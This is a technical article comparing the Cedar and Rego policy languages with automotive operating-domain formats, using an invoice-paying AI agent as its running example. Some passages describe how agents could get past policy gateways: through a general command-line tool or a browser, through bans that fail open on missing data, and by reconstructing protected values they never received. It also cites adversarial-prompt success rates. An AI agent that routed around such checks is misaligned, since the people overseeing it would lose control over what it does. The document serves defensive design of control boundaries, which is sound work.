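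Of the same two payments to Brandt, one is requested with no incident open. The tool name matches, Brandt is on the list, and the condition for `blocked` is false. That leaves `blocked` undefined, so Rego treats `not blocked` as true. All three expressions hold, so `allow` is true. The other payment is requested while an incident is open, so `blocked` is true and `not blocked` fails. No other rule makes `allow` true, so OPA uses the default, false.

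The ban works only because the author wrote `not blocked` into the rule. Suppose a colleague later wants to make sure that the rent is always paid and adds another rule:

```
allow if input.supplier == "Landlord Ltd"
```

Either rule can now make `allow` true, so the agent can pay the landlord during a security incident. An extra permit policy in Cedar wouldn't have this effect, because the forbid policy would still override it. A Rego author can get the same protection by adding a final rule that requires `allow` and `not blocked`, and having the payment software query only that rule. But every author and every program that queries OPA has to follow this convention.

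This version has the same weakness as the Cedar one. If the incident status is missing, `blocked` stays undefined and the payment goes through. The same could happen if OPA looks up the status on another server and the lookup fails, because by default a failed built-in function gives an undefined result and evaluation continues. A server that reports security incidents may well be unreachable during one, so it is safer to allow the payment only when the status confirms that no incident is open.

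### Checking an agent's tool calls

AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. It announced the full release of the policy feature on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A company stores its policies in a policy engine and attaches the engine to the gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway then blocks every tool call that no policy permits.

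In AWS's examples for AgentCore, Cedar's principal is a user identified by a login token, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context contains the arguments of the call. To use Rule 3 in AgentCore, the company would have to replace the test on the resource with a condition on the supplier named in the call.

The AgentCore gateway also applies the policies when an agent asks which tools are available, and leaves out any tool the policies would always deny. AWS argues that a model can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know about.

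According to its current documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS also offers Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. Standard Cedar policies depend only on the current request, but Dogwood handles permit and forbid the same way, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the gateway records decisions without acting on them, so a company can have a gateway and policies in place and still block nothing. A company can set this mode for a single policy or for the whole engine, and the engine's setting takes precedence. The mode is useful for testing a policy on real traffic, but an auditor who reads only the policies can't tell whether the gateway enforces them.

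The AI SDK, Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, can use OPA instead. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package that checks each tool call against a Rego policy before the call runs. The policy can allow the call, deny it or require a person's approval, in which case the agent waits. With the invoice agent, an 800-euro invoice could go to someone in the finance department for approval instead of failing.

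The AI SDK allows a call that matches no rule, unless the author has added a default that denies it, whereas AgentCore denies such a call. Without that default, an agent could freely use a new tool for changing suppliers' bank details if the company forgot to write a rule for it. However, the package refuses the call if OPA is unreachable or faulty.

The approval check also applies only to tools that the model calls directly. The AI SDK's developers warn that an agent with a general command-line tool can use it to get round a rule about a specific action. They recommend translating each command into the action it would perform, applying the rule to that action, and denying any command too unclear to translate. The invoice agent could get round a rule in the same way if it had a web browser and could log in to the company's bank.

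Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source layer between an agent and its tools, accepts rules written in Rego, Cedar or YAML. As of April 2026, the toolkit was in public preview and evaluated each call separately, so it couldn't detect a harmful series of calls that were individually acceptable.

Microsoft justifies the toolkit with an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. When safety instructions to the model were the only protection, over a quarter of the adversarial prompts succeeded. This result supports AWS's argument for a check outside the model, though both companies are promoting products that provide one.

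*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of a Cedar-based check, also by people with an interest in it. The paper describes a boundary between agents and business software, based on a system that the researchers' employer, the data company Redpanda, runs in production. The researchers tested four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A failure meant that protected data reached the agent or its answer, or that a forbidden change went through.

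Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% with instructions alone to 0.2% with the boundary. Agents also completed fewer tasks, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, presumably because some completions with instructions alone had depended on data or actions that the boundary was meant to block. When Millstone and colleagues counted only tasks completed safely, the completion rate was about 22 percentage points higher with the boundary. Even with the boundary, four answers contained a protected value that the agent had never received but had reconstructed.

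In these systems, the people who run the agent or are responsible for the data supply the policy. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent submit one itself. OAuth is a widely used protocol that lets a user give an application limited access to an account on another service. The application normally requests fixed permissions called scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. Liu and colleagues argue that scopes suit agents badly, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need to do for a task such as finding and buying a laptop.

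Under the proposal, the agent sends a Rego policy to an authorization server as a "behavioral constraint contract". If the server finds those limits acceptable for this agent and user, it issues an access token tied to the policy. The agent presents the token with each request, and the service that receives the request evaluates the policy before acting. This way, the same limits could apply to an agent across several companies' services, which a policy at one company's gateway can't achieve.

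Because the agent proposes its own limits, a lot depends on the server that approves them. The server doesn't have to understand Rego in full. It can approve a request based on a separate list of actions and locations, which Liu and colleagues admit is only an approximate check. They also recommend refusal by default but don't require it. An agent's policy could therefore allow more in its code than the list shows, although the service that evaluates the policy is still responsible for keeping to what the server approved.

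The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft submitted in June 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 11 December 2026. The IETF says to cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

### A narrow language or a general one

AWS's argument for Cedar starts from the premise that agents are hard to predict. A policy that limits an agent is useful only if people can work out what the policy does, so it has to be easier to reason about than the agent. English is too ambiguous for that. A program in a language like Python can do almost anything, including run forever or change data as a side effect, so it is hard to be sure what it won't do.

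Cedar gives up that power so that software can analyse a whole set of policies and find contradictions before anyone relies on them. This analysis becomes more valuable as a company adds tools and as more people, or language models, write its policies, because nobody can keep track of hundreds of interacting rules.

These reasons come from a vendor, and some are better supported than others. AWS says auditors without a technical background can understand a Cedar policy, but it supports this with a readable example, not a test with auditors. The claim about analysis is more convincing because AWS has limited what Cedar can express to keep its policies analyzable. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), rules about earlier actions don't work with Cedar's analysis tools, and AWS created a separate language for them instead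 of extending Cedar.

The argument for Rego is that permission is only one kind of policy. OPA's developers give the example of a rule that all software in a system must come from a trusted source, which doesn't depend on who is asking. They also mention questions that need more than a yes or no, such as which computers are running in the wrong region. With a general language, a company can use the same tools for all of these, base decisions on whatever data it has, and respond to circumstances the language's designers never considered.

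Agents strengthen this argument because a yes or no is often too crude for them. Millstone and colleagues needed their boundary to put some calls on hold, narrow others and remove confidential fields from the results. Cedar can't express any of these as a decision. They put the instructions in annotations (notes attached to a policy), which Cedar ignores, and wrote their own software to carry them out. They acknowledge that Cedar's analysis can't check how the boundary changes requests and results. A narrow language can keep permission rules simple, but if the job needs more than permissions, other code has to handle the added complexity.

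Cedar is probably the better choice for the invoice agent's outright bans, especially if several departments will add rules. Nobody can weaken a ban by adding a permission and forgetting an exception. Rego is more attractive if some payments should wait for approval, or if the company wants to check the agent's operating conditions separately. A Rego author can define them under their own name:

```
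in_domain if {
    input.ledger_age_minutes <= 15
    input.incident_open == false
}
```

The payment rule can require `in_domain`, and a monitor can query `in_domain` every minute, even when the agent hasn't requested a payment. In Cedar, the monitor would have to make up a request, perhaps with an action called "operate", because Cedar can't evaluate a policy without a principal, an action and a resource.

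## How do the languages handle types, units, operators and missing values?

The Rego condition `input.ledger_age_minutes <= 15` is correct only if the value is in minutes, and the rule doesn't enforce that. "Minutes" is just part of the field name, so if the accounting system sends hours under the same name, OPA still compares them with 15. ODDs have the same problem with rainfall, speed and lane width, but the driving formats are much stricter about units than the policy languages.

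### What kinds of value a rule can test

The OpenODD concept paper separates attributes from parameters. Attributes are Boolean, so rain is either part of an ODD or not. Parameters such as rainfall rate and droplet size describe the rain and have a numerical type, a unit and possibly a range. The concept also includes enumerations, which are fixed lists of allowed values, such as none, light, moderate and heavy.

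OpenSCENARIO DSL, one of the formats for OpenODD 1.0.0, has a fuller type system. According to ASAM's *7.3 Types*, every expression has a type that software can check before a scenario runs. The types include Booleans, strings, integers, floating-point numbers, lists, and structures that group several fields. Users can also define their own enumerations and extend them later. If two enumerations share a value, the user must specify which one they mean. In one example, two colour enumerations both contain `black`, and the comparison `black == black` produces an error. An agent's taxonomy could easily have the same clash, because both an invoice and a security incident can be "open".

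Cedar has Booleans, strings, 64-bit whole numbers, sets, records and entities. It also has special types for decimals, dates with times, durations and IP addresses. A Cedar decimal has at most four digits after the point. Rules can compare decimals but can't add them, so a company that wants to total payments inside a policy has to express the amounts as whole numbers of cents.

Rego uses the types of JSON (numbers, strings, Booleans, null, arrays and objects) and adds sets. It has no separate types for money or time. An author can supply a schema that declares which attributes exist and their types, but OPA doesn't require one.

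### Units in the driving formats

ASAM makes a unit compulsory for every quantity in the concept paper except a ratio. In the second trial syntax, the author states it once, in a MEASURE statement:

```
MEASURE rain_rate TYPE numeric UNITS mm/hr
```

The statement can also give a range and a default value. Later rules then use bare numbers, such as `rain_rate < 5`.

The paper doesn't consistently follow its own requirement. Under its general conventions, a number without a unit is in SI units, so a bare limit of 15 on the ledger's age would mean 15 seconds. But its parameter list gives the sun's elevation in "degrees/radians", and an elevation of 1 is just above the horizon in degrees but more than halfway up the sky in radians.

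The exemption for ratios is also risky. An ASAM example about snowfall statistics queries a database for a percentage and subtracts the result from a maximum of 1. If the database returns 30 for 30%, the share of time without snow comes out as −29. A compulsory unit would have made this confusion between a fraction and a percentage easier to see.

A number with a stated unit can still be wrong. In another example, the attribute `too_cold` means below 20 °C in the first trial syntax and below −20 °C in the second, although both specify Celsius.

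OpenSCENARIO DSL makes the unit part of the type. An author defines a physical type, such as speed, by the powers of the SI base units in it: metres to the power 1 and seconds to the power −1. Each unit of that type then has a factor and, if necessary, an offset, and software converts values with one formula:

base unit value = unit value × factor + offset

A kilometre has a factor of 1,000 and no offset. Fahrenheit also needs an offset, because its zero isn't at absolute zero. ASAM also shows a calculation with mixed units, which adds 10 metres to the distance covered in 3 seconds at 15 feet per second. Software converts the speed to 4.572 metres per second, multiplies by 3 to get 13.716 metres, and adds 10 to get 23.716 metres.

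Every physical value must include a unit. ASAM's *7.2 Language structure and syntax* specifies that the unit follows the number with no space. According to ASAM's *7.4 Expressions*, both sides of a comparison must have the same type after the language converts ordinary numbers, and it never converts physical types to other types. A rule that compares a length with the number 12 without a unit therefore fails the type check.

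The invoice agent's fourth rule, which requires ledger data no older than 15 minutes, could look like this:

```
type time is SI(s: 1)
unit min of time is SI(s: 1, factor: 60.0)
unit h of time is SI(s: 1, factor: 3600.0)
keep(ledger_age <= 15min)
```

If the age is `2h`, the software compares 7,200 seconds with 900 and finds that the ledger is too old.

The conversion still depends on someone entering the right factor. ASAM defines feet per second squared without a factor, as it does the metre. Taken literally, this makes an acceleration of one foot per second squared equal to one metre per second squared, which is more than three times the true value. The type check can't detect this mistake because the definition has the right powers of metres and seconds.

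It is less clear how much of this OpenODD 1.0.0 kept. ASAM's summary of the published standard doesn't mention units, but indirect evidence suggests that version 1.0.0 can probably express them. The standard covers how to represent an ODD in OpenSCENARIO DSL, where every physical value must have a unit. Users of the OpenODD DSL editor, which *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation* describes as following the ASAM standard, can also define quantities and units and then attach a unit type to a numerical attribute (*Define a Taxonomy*). It is uncertain whether version 1.0.0 still requires units in a YAML file or a spreadsheet.

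Other ODD tools don't use units. Skoglund and colleagues declare lane width in Pkl as a plain number, and the reader has to know that it is in metres. The permitted range can catch some unit mistakes, because Pkl would reject a width of 280 from an engineer who was thinking in centimetres. It helps less with the speed limit, which can be anything from 0 to 30. The example ODD sets the limit to 15, which passes the check whether the engineer means kilometres per hour or metres per second (54 km/h).

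### Fifty thousand what?

Suppose the company writes the first rule, at most 500 euros per payment, as a ban in Cedar:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
when { context.amount > 50000 };
```

The author meant the limit of 50,000 to be in cents, which is 500 euros, but the payment tool takes its amount in euros. When the agent requests a payment of 50,000 euros to Brandt, an approved supplier, the ban doesn't apply because 50,000 isn't greater than 50,000. The policy for approved suppliers permits the payment, so Cedar returns Allow for a hundred times the intended limit.

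The gateway checked the same number that the tool received, which normally protects well against a model that writes something false. But the author and the tool used different units for that number.

This mistake could go unnoticed for a long time, because ordinary invoices for 300 euros still pass correctly. The reverse mistake is much easier to find. If the author wrote 500, meaning euros, and the tool sent the amount in cents, Cedar would refuse everything above 5 euros, and users would soon complain.

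Cedar's decimal type can help a little in catching unit mistakes. A policy writer can write the limit as `decimal("500.00")`, which looks like euros, and declare the amount as a decimal in the schema. A tool that sends 300 euros as the whole number 30000 is then using the wrong type. Naming the field `amountCents` or testing a payment just above the limit would also help. Neither language can check that the tool's developers interpreted the field correctly.

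The same thing can happen to the fourth rule. The author writes `context.ledgerAge <= 15` and means minutes, but the accounting system reports the age in hours. For the four-hour-old ledger that led the agent to pay an invoice twice, the system would have sent 4, and the check would have passed. The check fails only when the data are more than 15 hours old.

Here the policy languages have a better remedy. The accounting system can send the time of its last update instead of an age. In Cedar, the condition becomes:

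```
context.now.durationSince(context.ledgerUpdated) <= duration("15m")
```

Cedar can't read a clock, so the application has to supply the current time. Rego can read one, and its functions turn dates and durations into nanoseconds:

```
time.now_ns() - time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.ledger_updated)
    <= time.parse_duration_ns("15m")
```

RFC 3339 is a common internet format for dates and times. Either version removes the bare number, whose unit the author and the accounting system could interpret differently.

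Time zone errors can still let old data pass this check. German summer time is two hours ahead of UTC. If the accounting system labels local time as UTC, data from two hours ago appear new. Fresh data appear to come from two hours in the future, so a second condition that rejects negative ages would expose the error quickly.

Rego also has a function, `units.parse`, that reads strings such as "10K" as numbers. It handles prefixes for thousands or millions, but it doesn't check the unit of measurement, such as euros or bytes.

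### The metre that VeriODD drops

A unit in the source file is no protection if a later program throws it away. VeriODD, the tool by Rafie and colleagues that translates ODDs into formal logic, reads the parking assistant's minimum length from YAML as `> 12 m`. The output for the solver is:

```
(declare-const parking_lot_length Int)
...
(> parking_lot_length 12)
```

The formula no longer includes the metre sign, and the length is now a whole number. The measured length in the example, `= 13`, also has no unit, but both values happen to be in metres. If a sensor reported centimetres, a 9-metre space would be recorded as 900 and easily satisfy the formula.

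The integer type causes a separate problem because it can't represent a length such as 12.5 metres. If the software in front of VeriODD cuts off the fraction, the length becomes 12 and the assistant refuses a space that is long enough, which is an inconvenience. For an upper limit, cutting off the fraction would be dangerous, because 15.9 minutes would become 15 and pass.

VeriODD also replaces the lists of allowed values for surface and location with free text. Snow counts as a problem only if the text is exactly "snow_covered". If the sensor software sent "snow-covered" and no earlier step rejected it, the formula would treat the surface as neither puddle nor snow, and the space on the shoulder would count as inside the ODD. An enumeration in the output would rule out this misspelling.

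### Euros and tokens aren't like metres

The conversion formula in OpenSCENARIO DSL relies on a constant conversion factor, which exists for kilometres and hours but not for several quantities that matter for agents.

An invoice for 540 US dollars breaks the limit of 500 euros at an exchange rate of 1.05 dollars per euro (about 514 euros), but complies at 1.10 (about 491 euros). The rule's author therefore has to decide whose exchange rate to use and whether to include the bank's fee. The rate can also go out of date, like the ledger, so the rule's author has to decide how old it may be.

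OpenSCENARIO DSL has no physical type for money, because it builds physical types only from SI base units and the radian. An author could use a structure with an amount and a currency instead. But ASAM defines two structures as equal only if they are the same object, so the author would have to compare the fields to find that two separate records of 500 euros match.

Currencies divide into different numbers of smaller units, so a limit of 50,000 in the smallest unit means 500 euros, 50,000 yen or 50 Kuwaiti dinars. A euro has 100 cents and a dinar has 1,000 fils, while the yen has no smaller unit. It's probably simplest to set a separate limit for each currency the agent may use and refuse all others.

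Limits on an AI model's workload are often set in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Different models use different programs, called tokenizers, to split text into tokens. The same contract might come to 9,000 tokens for one model and 11,000 for another, and no fixed factor converts one count into the other, because the ratio changes with the language and the kind of text. If the company switches models, a limit of 100,000 tokens allows a different amount of reading than before, even though nobody has edited the rule. A useful unit would have to name the tokenizer, as in "tokens by the tokenizer of model X". A budget in euros would be less affected by the switch, although the price of a token also changes.

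### Operators

The languages share the basic comparisons. Otherwise they differ quite a lot, as the table shows. The OpenODD column describes the concept paper.

| | OpenODD concept | OpenSCENARIO DSL | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data types | Boolean, numbers, enumerations | Boolean, numbers, strings, physical types, lists, structures | Boolean, strings, integers, decimals, dates, durations, internet addresses, sets, records, entities | JSON types and sets |
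| Ranges | minimum and maximum | `[3..5]` after `in` | two comparisons | two comparisons |
| Enumerations | yes | yes, extendable | entity types with a fixed list of members | through a schema or a set |
| Units | compulsory except for ratios | part of the type, automatic conversion | only in durations | functions that parse strings |
| Arithmetic | `+ - * / %` and floor division | `+ - * / %` | `+ - *` on integers | `+ - * / %` |
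| Implication | `=>` in the first trial syntax | `=>` | none, use "or" | none, use several rules |
| Tests over sets | `in`, `not in` | `in`, `has`, `count`, `filter`, `map` | `contains`, `containsAll`, `containsAny` | `in`, `some`, `every`, `count` |
| External functions | yes | yes | no | yes |

Cedar leaves out division to keep policies easy to analyse, so a policy that compares an amount in cents with a limit in euros has to multiply the limit by 100 instead of dividing the amount.

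An implication operator is convenient for the dependencies that ODDs are full of, but it can mislead an author who is writing a limit. Suppose the company adds a currency to its first rule:

```
keep(currency == EUR => amount <= 500)
```

A payment of 9,000 dollars isn't in euros, so the first half of the implication is false and the payment satisfies the constraint. The author should have joined the two conditions with `and`, which would refuse the payment. In Cedar, the author has to write "A implies B" as "not A, or B", which is clumsier but spells out the case in which A is false.

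The biggest practical difference is probably in tests over sets. Suppose the payment tool accepts a batch of invoices in a single call, and every one of them must be at most 500 euros. In Rego, the condition is:

```
every payment in input.payments { payment.amount <= 500 }
```

OpenSCENARIO DSL can express the same thing as "no payment has an amount above 500":

```
not payments.has(it.amount > 500)
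```

Cedar can't do this, because it has no way to apply a condition to each member of a set. Its `containsAll` can check that every supplier in the batch is on an approved list, but it can't compare each amount with a limit. The application would have to send each payment as a separate request or work out the largest amount itself. If it worked out the largest amount, part of the rule would be in the application's code, where people reading the policy couldn't see it.

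A combined format would also have to account for keywords that mean different things in different languages. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, `has` tests whether any member of a list meets a condition, while in Cedar it tests whether an attribute exists.

ASAM requires a definition of the inputs and results of every external function that an ODD calls, but the function's code, written in a language such as C or Python, stays outside the ODD. Two companies could therefore get different answers from identical ODD files if their libraries differ. ASAM also warns that calling a method in OpenSCENARIO DSL can have side effects, so evaluating a condition might change something, which would be undesirable when checking an agent's limits.

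### When the incident status is missing

Suppose the incident server crashes, so the agent's next request, to pay Brandt 300 euros, arrives without the incident status. Both versions of the fifth rule allow the payment. Cedar skips the forbid policy because reading `context.incidentOpen` causes an error, and in Rego `not blocked` is true because `blocked` is undefined. Cedar's response includes the error, but OPA's looks like any other approval.

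The fourth rule works better as a condition for permission. If the ledger's age is missing, Cedar skips the permit policy that raised the error and returns Deny, because no other policy permits the payment. In Rego, the condition is undefined, so `allow` falls back to false. In both languages, missing data leads to a refusal when the condition is part of a permission and to an approval when it is part of a ban.

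An explicit test for the attribute repairs the ban. In Cedar:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
unless {
    context has incidentOpen && context.incidentOpen == false
};
```

If the attribute is missing, the first half of the condition is false, so Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half and there is no error. The exception doesn't apply, and Cedar refuses the payment. The new version also handles a status of the wrong type. If the server sends the text "closed" instead of false, the comparison is false and the ban still applies. Cedar would have ignored the original policy in this case because it would have produced an error.

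In Rego, replacing `not blocked` with `input.incident_open == false` is enough to stop the payment when `incident_open` is missing. An undefined value isn't equal to false, so the payment rule fails and OPA returns the default. The similar expression `not input.incident_open` would still let the payment through.

A schema is the other repair. A Cedar schema can declare `incidentOpen` as a required Boolean in every payment request:

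```
action payInvoice appliesTo {
    principal: Agent,
    resource: Supplier,
    context: { incidentOpen: Bool }
};
```

The company needs two checks. The first compares the policies with the schema before anyone uses them. It finds misspelt attributes and rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute without first testing for it. The second compares each incoming request with the schema. If the application skips this check, a policy that passed the first one can still be applied to a request without an incident status. When a request fails the second check, the application gets an error instead of a decision and has to treat the error as a refusal.

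Even together, the two checks don't prevent every error. Cedar's whole numbers go up to about 9.2 quintillion, and a calculation that goes higher fails. Suppose a forbid policy converts euros to cents with `context.amountEuros * 100 > 50000`. An amount of 100 quadrillion euros makes the multiplication overflow, so Cedar skips the policy even though the payment is far over the limit. No bank would make that payment, but an agent can write any number into a tool call, and a limit on deleted records could have the same flaw. It's therefore better to convert the limit than the agent's number.

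OPA can also check Rego rules against an optional schema in advance. Without a schema, a typo such as `input.incdent_open` in a ban always evaluates to undefined, so the ban never takes effect. The advance check doesn't inspect the requests that arrive later, but a policy can do that with the built-in function `json.match_schema`.

Unlike Cedar, Rego has a null value, and programs often send null in JSON when they have no data. Rego can compare values of different types, and it ranks null below every number, so `null <= 15` is true. The `ledger_age_minutes` condition in the fourth rule would therefore accept a ledger of unknown age. Adding `is_number(input.ledger_age_minutes)` prevents this. The version with timestamps doesn't have this problem, because the parsing function fails on null.

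### Does a yes-or-no boundary help?

ASAM requires OpenODD to place every situation inside or outside the ODD, including uncertain ones. Cedar also returns only two decisions, but an individual Cedar policy can evaluate to true, false or an error, and a Rego condition can be undefined. ASAM's requirement doesn't rule out a third result of this kind, because it applies to complete situations, in which every attribute has a value. A car with a broken rain sensor can't determine which situation it is in. The permissive and restrictive modes don't resolve this, because they deal with attributes that the definition leaves out, not missing sensor readings.

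ASAM's comparison with an SQL query suggests how OpenODD might handle missing values, although the concept paper doesn't specify this. In SQL, a condition on a missing value is unknown, and so is its negation. A query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. If the incident status is missing, "no incident is open" is unknown, so the query excludes the row and the agent is outside its domain. This is the safe result, whereas `not` in Rego does the reverse.

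By contrast, ASAM's OpenSCENARIO DSL lets the software fill in an unspecified parameter with any value that satisfies the constraints, perhaps at random. This suits a language for generating tests, because a tester who doesn't care about the weather can leave it out and get any permitted weather. A monitor that treated a missing incident status this way could choose "no incident" and continue.

VeriODD, by Rafie and colleagues, has this problem in practice. It uses a solver to check whether the ODD and the measured conditions can all be true together. If the measurements leave out an attribute, the solver can assign it a value. For example, the snow-covered parking space on the shoulder is outside the ODD. If its location is missing from the measurements, the solver can assign one that is neither on the shoulder nor in the vehicle's lane, and then report that the conditions are compatible.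 To be safe, the software would also have to check whether any possible location puts the space outside the ODD, and refuse if one does.

For the invoice agent, it may be easier to make "unknown" an ordinary value. The incident status could be an enumeration of open, closed and unknown, and the software that queries the incident server would set it to unknown whenever the server failed to answer. A rule that allows payments only when the status is closed would then always either allow or deny a payment, and the company could see from its logs how often the agent stopped because of an open incident and how often because the status was unknown.

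## What can be proved about a domain or a policy before it is used?

Tests cover only the requests somebody thinks of. Someone testing Rule 1 might try payments of 300, 500 and 501 euros but never try one that lacks an incident status. A proof covers every possible request because it works from the rule itself rather than from a sample of cases.

An ODD and a permission policy both return true or false, so engineers can ask the same four questions about either. In this table, A and B are definitions, and x is a situation or a request.

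| Question | Formula | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: does A accept this x? | A(x) = true | May the agent pay Brandt 300 euros now? |
| Satisfiability: does A accept anything? | A(x) = true for at least one x | Is there any payment the agent may make? |
| Containment: does B accept everything that A accepts? | A(x) AND NOT B(x) has no solution | Does the new policy stay within the old one? |
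| Equivalence: do A and B accept exactly the same things? | neither A(x) AND NOT B(x) nor B(x) AND NOT A(x) has a solution | Did tidying up the rules leave every decision the same? |

Evaluation is easy because a program can put the values into the rule and work out the result. The other questions concern every possible x, and there are far too many to try. For these, engineers use an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories", meaning theories such as arithmetic). The solver returns SAT if it finds values that satisfy a logical formula and UNSAT if it proves that none exist. Given the conditions amount ≤ 500 and amount > 500, it derives a contradiction without trying any amounts. With some kinds of formula, it runs out of time or returns "unknown".

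A is contained in B if B accepts everything A accepts. The solver uses the formula to search for a counterexample, an x that A accepts and B rejects. If it proves that no such x exists, A is contained in B.

In the user stories of ASAM's concept paper, a test engineer needs to know whether an ODD contradicts itself, which is a satisfiability check. A data scientist with two versions of an ODD needs to know which scenarios the change added or removed, which requires checking containment in each direction.

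### From a YAML file to a solver

VeriODD, the tool by Rafie and colleagues, automatically translates an ODD file for a solver. A parser breaks the YAML file into a tree of modules and conditions. VeriODD then writes each module as a function in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, and turns each measured value of the COD into an assertion, a statement that has to be true. The user picks a module to check, and VeriODD combines the functions and assertions into one script and runs it in the Z3 solver. It can also write the ODD as an ordinary logical formula for a person to review.

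For the parking assistant, after the definitions of the supported and unsupported modules, the script should look like this:

```
(define-fun parking_lot_conditions () Bool
  (and supported_parking_lot_conditions
       (not unsupported_parking_lot_conditions)))

(assert (= location "on_shoulder"))
(assert (= surface "snow_covered"))
(assert (= is_curve true))
(assert (= parking_lot_length 13))
(assert parking_lot_conditions)
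(check-sat)
```

SMT-LIB puts an operator before its arguments, so `(= parking_lot_length 13)` means that the length equals 13. The last line has Z3 look for values that make all the assertions true. As in the earlier worked example, these measurements put the space outside the ODD. They therefore contradict the assertion about the top-level module, and Z3 returns UNSAT.

If the user leaves out the four measurements, the same script checks satisfiability. Z3 then searches for values that fit the ODD and might return a dry 13-metre space on a curve. One such space is enough to show that the ODD isn't empty.

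Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests that each compare VeriODD's translation with the expected output. They also tried VeriODD on carmakers' own material, which they can't publish. To measure speed, they checked 10 to 5,000 situations against one ODD with 6 variables and another with 1,000. The total time grew roughly linearly with the number of situations, as you would expect, since the test started a fresh solver for each one.

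That test measures the job for which a solver is least useful. When every measurement is known, a few lines of ordinary code could check a situation and give the same answer. A solver is more useful when a measurement is missing, such as the parking space's location. The safe test is then a containment check, where A is the set of all situations that fit the known measurements and B is the ODD.

### Rules that can never apply

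In an AWS example, a policy permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, because its writer used "and" where they meant "or". A customer can't have two tiers at once, so the policy can never permit a refund. A solver finds this by checking whether any request could satisfy the policy's conditions.

Two policies can also be fine separately but together allow nothing. In another of AWS's examples, a permit policy allows refunds below 100 dollars for Gold customers, while a forbid policy blocks refunds below 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers. Every amount below 100 is also below 500, so "permit AND NOT forbid" has no solution. The opposite mistake is a policy that allows everything, such as one that permits orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units. The solver detects this by searching for an order that the policy rejects and proving that none exists.

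A ban that never applies is more dangerous than a permission that never applies, which a company will probably notice when somebody's refund fails. Suppose the invoice agent's ODD uses INCLUDE_AND to exclude situations in which the incident status is both "open" and "confirmed". The status can't have both values, so the exclusion is always false and the agent keeps paying during every incident. Engineers need to check the exclusions separately, because the ODD as a whole still accepts many situations and a check of only the top-level module would find nothing wrong.

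### The city and the car

ASAM's concept paper compares the ODD of a city with that of a vehicle. The city's ODD describes what an automated vehicle has to be ready for on its streets. These are the entries that matter most:

| | City | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | low, medium, high | low, medium |
| Road users | no lorries | no cyclists |
| Weather | sun, rain, fog, snow | sun, rain |

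The vehicle is suitable if its ODD covers everything in the city's, so the formula to check is:

City AND NOT Vehicle

Containment fails because the city includes conditions outside the vehicle's operating domain. A cyclist on a quiet street in sunshine is enough to show this, and dense traffic, fog and snow are also counterexamples. ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself in this city.

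A solver normally returns only one counterexample. To find the rest, the engineer can add a condition such as "no cyclists" and run the check again. This is slower than reading ASAM's two short lists, but more reliable. ASAM's diagram of the city's ODD also includes ramps and highway exits, which are absent from the vehicle's ODD. In restrictive mode they would also be counterexamples, but ASAM's list of differences omits them.

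The vehicle can handle lorries, and the city has none. A lorry therefore satisfies "Vehicle AND NOT City", but the vehicle's extra capability does no harm.

The speeds are harder to compare. The city lists traffic at up to 60 km/h and the vehicle lists 50 km/h. ASAM says this isn't a problem in itself, because the city's number is the speed of other traffic and the vehicle's is its own top speed. A slow car can drive in faster traffic if it can cope. But both diagrams list the number as "speed" under "traffic", so a solver would report traffic at 55 km/h as a counterexample. Engineers first have to give the two quantities different names, and the vehicle's ODD then still needs a limit on the speed of surrounding traffic.

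### From 500 to 5,000 euros

Now suppose somebody edits Rule 1 and raises the limit for a single payment from 500 to 5,000 euros. With the supplier and incident rules included, the policies before and after the edit are:

Old = approved AND amount ≤ 500 AND NOT incident

New = approved AND amount ≤ 5,000 AND NOT incident

To find out whether the edit grants anything extra, the solver looks for a solution of "New AND NOT Old". The old policy rejects a payment if the supplier isn't approved, the amount is over 500 or an incident is open. The new policy already requires an approved supplier and no incident, which leaves only one way to satisfy both halves:

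approved AND 500 < amount ≤ 5,000 AND NOT incident

The new policy allows a payment of 501 euros to Brandt with no incident open, and the old one doesn't, so the new policy isn't contained in the old one. A request that satisfies "Old AND NOT New" would need an amount that is both at most 500 and over 5,000, which is impossible, so the edit removes no permissions.

The solver has to analyze all the policies together. If the security team has separately forbidden payments above 500 euros, raising the limit in the permit policy changes no decisions.

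In both containment checks, the left side of the formula is what can happen, and the right side is what somebody has prepared for or approved. For the car, the city's streets determine which situations can occur, and the ODD records the ones its engineers designed for. For payments, the new policy determines which ones can go through, and the old policy records the ones the company had approved. A larger ODD makes the car more suitable, while a larger new policy is a cause for concern, because the ODD is on the right side of the formula and the new policy is on the left.

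The ODD check is easier to cheat than the policy check. Anyone could remove the snow counterexample by adding snow to the vehicle's file, without improving the car's braking. A wider ODD is a claim about the car that needs evidence from tests, while a wider policy takes effect as soon as the gateway loads it.

### Did the rewrite change anything?

Two containment checks, one in each direction, are enough to classify any edit. The table uses the four labels in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced open-source tools for checking Cedar policies.

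| New AND NOT Old | Old AND NOT New | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no solution | no solution | Equivalent |
| solution | no solution | More permissive |
| no solution | solution | Less permissive |
| solution | solution | Incomparable |

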